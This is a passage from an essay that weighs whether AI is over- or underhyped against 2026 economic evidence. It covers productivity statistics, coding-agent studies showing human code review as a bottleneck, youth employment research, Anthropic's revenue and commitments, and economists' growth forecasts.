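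Kapoor and his co-authors place opinions about AI on a chart with two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and the other for how seriously they take the obstacles. Many AI executives score high on the first and low on the second, for instance when they predict a century of progress in a few years. Some of the industry's strongest critics do too, since they also assume that everything depends on how capable AI becomes. People who mainly want to protect existing professions and rules are in the opposite corner. Kapoor and his co-authors take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, and have founded a research organisation called STABL to work on that basis.

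Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and testing and approval take eight. If AI makes discovery four times as fast, the total falls only from twelve years to nine. Even instant discovery would leave eight years. Cutting testing and approval in half would save four years, compared with three from the faster discovery. The researchers complain that people tend to stop once they have found the bottleneck, when they should ask whether computer simulations or better regulation could widen it.

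This is a stronger argument than Chollet's for expecting slow change, because it depends less on what the next model can do. If an AI system learns to do something Chollet thought impossible, he loses one of his reasons, but the trial still takes eight years. Kapoor and his co-authors still think capability matters, though. In their tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that leading AI agents produced.

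AI's abilities can get ahead of its use. For example, in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Jason Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with today's AI could do most of what 35 people did when he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers. This is an experienced manager's judgement rather than the result of a trial. Many of his friends and former colleagues disliked the idea, and Furman distinguishes between whether AI could replace the staff and whether it should. Young economists learn their trade by doing that work, so an office might have good reasons to keep hiring them even if it could manage without them.

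### Underhyped, or mostly hype?

People who disagree about hype often mean different things by it. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts claims about AI by valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness and trajectory, and uses these to compare four common narratives, which she calls hype, doom, denial and normalcy. Someone who says AI is overhyped may mean that it works badly now, or that it won't improve as fast as promised. Chollet mainly means the second, since he considers present systems extremely useful.

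In *The Myth of AGI*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender (2025), two prominent critics of the industry, call AGI a "vague signifier" that helps executives raise money and avoid accountability. OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft, which depended on an event it never properly defined, supports their complaint about vagueness. But an ill-defined goal doesn't make the existing products useless. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), the machine-learning pioneer Michael Jordan shows similar contempt for the vocabulary, calling "superintelligence" a science-fiction term, but he respects the technology and treats AI as an economic and social phenomenon worth studying.

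Quiggin argues that generative AI is overhyped because he sees very little productivity growth four years after ChatGPT's launch. That is a good argument against anyone who promised tenfold gains, but it doesn't count for much against Chollet's view that the technology is transformative. Even if AI added half a percentage point to growth each year, output would be only about 2% higher after four years, which would be hard to detect.

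Others think the public still expects too little. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI, leaving the debate to the right. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but investors also want their forecasts to be true, and neither group's wishes are evidence about AI.

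The better evidence that AI is underhyped is that forecasts of its abilities in mathematics and long software tasks proved too cautious in 2026. For those abilities to change the economy quickly, AI would have to avoid being held back by slow organisations, most plausibly through new companies. A start-up has no old procedures to replace or staff to retrain, so it can design its work around AI from the beginning. Start-ups could then take customers from established firms faster than those firms could reorganise. This would work better in software or advertising than in medicine, where a new company has to run the same clinical trials as an old one.

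## Economic evidence on hype and on impact

Investment, revenue and productivity measure different things. Investment reflects what investors expect AI to earn. Revenue measures current demand, including from customers who are only trying the product out. Productivity, or output per hour worked, comes closest to measuring AI's effect on the economy, but many other things also affect it. People who think AI is underrated usually cite investment and revenue, while sceptics usually cite productivity.

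### Chollet and Brown on tenfold gains

In August 2025 Chollet pointed out that nearly half of American workers used language models, yet productivity was growing more slowly than in 2020. According to TBPN Digest's *AI productivity gains not showing up in economic data* (2025), he relied on a survey from that summer in which the share was 45.9%. He contrasted the slower growth with what he called a consensus in 2023 that workers would become ten times as productive. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the tenfold claim had never been widespread, and that people in 2023 were mostly arguing about whether language models could reason at all.

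Simple arithmetic is enough to reject the tenfold claim. If 46% of workers produced ten times as much and everyone else produced the same as before, total output would be about five times as large. A modest benefit would be much harder to see. If each of those workers saved two hours of a 40-hour week and spent them on equally useful work, output per hour would rise by about 2.4% in total, or a little under one percentage point a year since ChatGPT's release. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next.

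The two-hour figure may also be too high. *Russell's Teapot*, a sceptical article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, cites a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers. In that survey, 40% of non-managers said AI saved them no time, and another 27% said it saved them less than two hours a week. Among executives, 43% said it saved them more than eight hours a week.

The year 2020 is also a poor baseline because the pandemic closed restaurants and shops, where output per hour is low, and so raised the average for people still at work. Neither Chollet nor Brown offered evidence of how many people had made the tenfold claim.

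### US productivity in 2026

The newest figures look better than those Chollet cited. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in American nonfarm businesses rose about 1.2% in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annualised rate of 4.9%, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. The bureau first estimated the annualised rate at 3.6%, so a single quarter's figure can change substantially within weeks.

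Growth over a full year is more reliable. Productivity was 2.4% higher than in the third quarter of 2025, revised up from the figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. If the old rate had continued, output per hour would now be about 5% lower. But ChatGPT appeared almost halfway through the period since 2019, so AI can't explain the whole improvement. Recent growth is also close to the average since 1947, which is 2.2% a year.

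Workers' share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Replacing labour with software would lower this share, but it was already falling long before generative AI. An INET article notes that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman both think AI is already raising American productivity, but the article itself predicts a small net effect. The national figures are compatible with either view.

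### Why gains may come late

Measured productivity can fall while a company is making a sensible investment. If a firm whose 100 employees each produce one unit a day takes five of them off their usual work to redesign its procedures around AI, output falls to 95 units and measured productivity drops by 5%. The new procedures are an asset, as a new machine would be, but statisticians count the machine as output and mostly leave out the procedures. If the redesign later raises production to 115 units, measured productivity jumps. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

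*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* found such a curve among American manufacturers, where companies that adopted AI did worse at first, but earlier adopters later grew faster. Its data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and the later gains apply only to companies that survived.

Computers are the usual precedent for a technology that is slow to raise measured productivity. When Solow complained in 1987 that they were missing from the productivity statistics, they were still a small share of companies' equipment, so even a high return on them would have added little to national output. Language models have spread much faster, which removes that cause of delay.

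The claim that gains lag adoption can explain away any disappointing number, so it needs its own test. If the gains are only delayed, they should keep growing after a company adopts AI, and they should be larger where the company also changed how it works. If the effect is weak, the gains should level off soon after adoption. Software development is the best place to test this, because developers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work.

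### Where the gains in software go

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI tools unnoticed. With all the tools combined, developers saved 180% more changes to their code. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases.

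Agents that write code alongside the developer increased the number of lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%, so counting lines greatly overstates the benefit. Even releases overstate what customers gained. Developers published more new apps on four large app marketplaces, but people didn't use new apps more in the first three months after launch.

Developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project. A randomised trial avoids this problem. Demirer and colleagues cite one from 2025 in which AI agents slowed experienced developers by 19%, although most studies of AI at work, usually with older tools, find gains of 15% to 50%.

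Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a standard economic formula for combining two inputs. In its simplest form, with equal weights, it is:

output = (0.5 × code^r + 0.5 × human work^r)^(1/r)

The value of r depends on how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. If both inputs start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%. Unlimited code would add hardly anything more, because people would still have to review and release it. The equal weights are only for illustration, and the full model applies the formula at several stages, but the example shows how a programmer could accurately report writing code ten times as fast while the company's output rose by about a quarter.

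Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same problem inside companies. They compared how companies changed after adopting AI with how others changed that adopted it later or not at all, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Their August version drew attention in October, when Ars Technica reported that human review had absorbed the gains from AI coding. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a November revision that uses newer data and is more favourable to AI.

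| Effect of coding agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Companies | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Sets of changes submitted for review | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | No significant rise, and at most 12% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

The new estimate for finished tasks is above the August version's upper limit. A lag could explain the increase, but so could the better models released in the extra months or the change in the sample of companies. Comparing early and late adopters in the same month, when both had the same models available, could help separate the effect of a lag from that of better models.

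Woodruff reports that code changes took 56% longer to get approved. Companies responded by putting 23% less labour into writing code and 43% more into reviewing it. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, so the reviewers seem to have been doing useful work. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't quickly clear the queue, because people who already knew the code did 83% of reviews. Most of the companies had bought AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

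Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer blames ways of working that predate AI and recommends smaller teams and more effort on the later stages. This is part of the explanation, and it supports Kapoor and his co-authors, who expect organisations to change more slowly than models. But companies also keep human reviewers because they don't trust models to judge whether a change is sound. A more reliable model would therefore ease this bottleneck, but it couldn't shorten the waiting time in a clinical trial.

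### Jobs for young workers

Several economists have looked for AI's effect on employment among young people, since companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They found that, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI relative to less exposed occupations, with no such fall among experienced workers.

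The economists revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* in August 2026. According to 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, a simpler measure of the gap had widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, mostly because companies hired fewer people. The gap would be 19% if employment rose by 10% in the least exposed occupations and fell by 11% in the most exposed, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

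The revision also gives reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it predates the wide use of generative AI. It is also larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. When the researchers allow for changes in each company's overall hiring, the results depend more on the choice of statistical model. Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson as seeing "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction".

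Evidence from France is similar. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause that affects young workers generally.

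Higher interest rates are one possible explanation for the decline in hiring. INET's article points out that hiring rates have fallen in every American industry since November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, and attributes much of the decline in tech hiring to companies that hired too many people when borrowing was nearly free. It also cites a Federal Reserve study of more than a million firms that found no link between AI adoption and fewer job postings.

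Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate didn't rise significantly that summer either.

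Their result and the 19% gap can both be right. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café instead isn't counted in the exposed occupation, but isn't unemployed either. That person may have lost a good deal of income and training, so a steady unemployment rate doesn't rule out harm. Together, the studies make a modest effect on entry-level hiring plausible and rule out the mass unemployment that some commentators predicted in 2023.

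### Revenue, commitments and falling prices

Demand is much easier to document. Nolan (2026) cites the company's stock-market filing in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reporting that revenue reached $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, down from 144% growth in the quarter before.

Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge for convertible notes that had risen in value. Its operating loss, which excludes that charge, was $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic attributed the operating loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and without those charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

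These figures count against INET's argument that no AI company has a feasible path to profit. They don't refute it, because Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months, slightly more than the $68 billion the company would take in if sales stopped growing. Anthropic could easily pay that $70 billion with a few more quarters like the last one, but paying the later commitments depends on growth that hasn't happened yet.

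AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Those projections were hype in the sense that they were too high, even though OpenAI's sales are large.

The largest sums are commitments to future spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October 2026. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Adding Anthropic's commitments to it could count the same data centre twice, because an AI company may promise to rent a data centre that a cloud company has promised to build.

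The Bank of England's Financial Stability Report of November 2026 called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters, and warned that stress in one area could therefore spread more easily. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The warning is about who would lose money if profits disappointed, not whether AI is useful.

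In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

Cheaper models benefit customers but make it harder for developers to recover their investment. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Revenue can therefore understate how much people use AI, and it can fall even when they aren't using it less.

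### Growth forecasts

Economists' forecasts differ mainly in how much work they expect AI to take over. Daron Acemoglu of MIT made one of the lowest forecasts in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that companies would find it worth automating 23% of those within ten years, and that automation would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the three figures gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade.

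INET reports that economists in a recent survey expected AI to add about 0.2 percentage points to US productivity growth in 2030, close to an estimate by Alexander Arnon for the Penn Wharton Budget Model. In 2023, Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add about 1.5 points a year over a decade of widespread adoption. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found growth about ten times as fast as today's plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, because an economy could then expand its workforce as fast as it could build computers. However, they thought high confidence was unwarranted.

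| Forecast | Effect on yearly growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 0.07 points | Companies automate about 5% of tasks in ten years |
| Economists' survey | About 0.2 points in 2030 | Growth stays close to past trends |
| Goldman Sachs | About 1.5 points | AI can do up to a quarter of current work, and most companies adopt it |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Perhaps ten times current growth | AI can replace people in nearly all work |

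Small changes in the assumptions matter because the forecasters multiply them together. Doubling each of Acemoglu's three figures would raise his result eightfold, to about 5% over the decade. His 23% came from a study of the cost of image-recognition systems, and if costs fall as fast as Epoch AI estimates, companies will find many more tasks worth automating. The software studies suggest a downward correction, since the amount of code rose much more than finished output when code became easier to produce.

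INET uses Arnon's estimate to argue that the investment won't pay off. It calculates that AI would add $2.9 trillion to American output between 2025 and 2035, while the industry would invest $4.5 trillion. But the extra output wouldn't stop in 2035. If the annual gain grew steadily over that period, it would reach about $500 billion by 2035 and cover the $1.6 trillion shortfall in just over three more years. However, AI chips wear out or become obsolete, so companies would have to keep investing to keep the benefit.

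### Would the figures differ if AGI were near?

Nearly all the economic figures for 2026 could be the same whether a lab builds AGI in 2028 or models hardly improve after 2026. Companies commit trillions of dollars because they expect future demand, and they can be wrong. Customers pay Anthropic for what its models do now. Productivity in the third quarter reflects tools that companies adopted months or years earlier. Managers may hire fewer beginners because existing tools are good enough for simple tasks, and engineers can keep making an existing ability cheaper without adding a new one.

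The review bottleneck could be more informative. Woodruff describes two projections by Chen and Stratton of software output to 2031. If review continues at its present pace, output rises by 58% and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341%, or about 35% a year. Growth near the higher projection, with no increase in serious faults, would suggest that models had acquired judgement they now lack.

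Even that would be evidence from one occupation, for which labs have an unusual amount of training data. Under Chollet's definition, a better sign would be AI quickly becoming useful in work that was new to it and its developers, such as applying a law passed the week before. National statistics don't record this, and they would show much the same rise in productivity if companies spent ten years putting the models of 2026 to work in every office.
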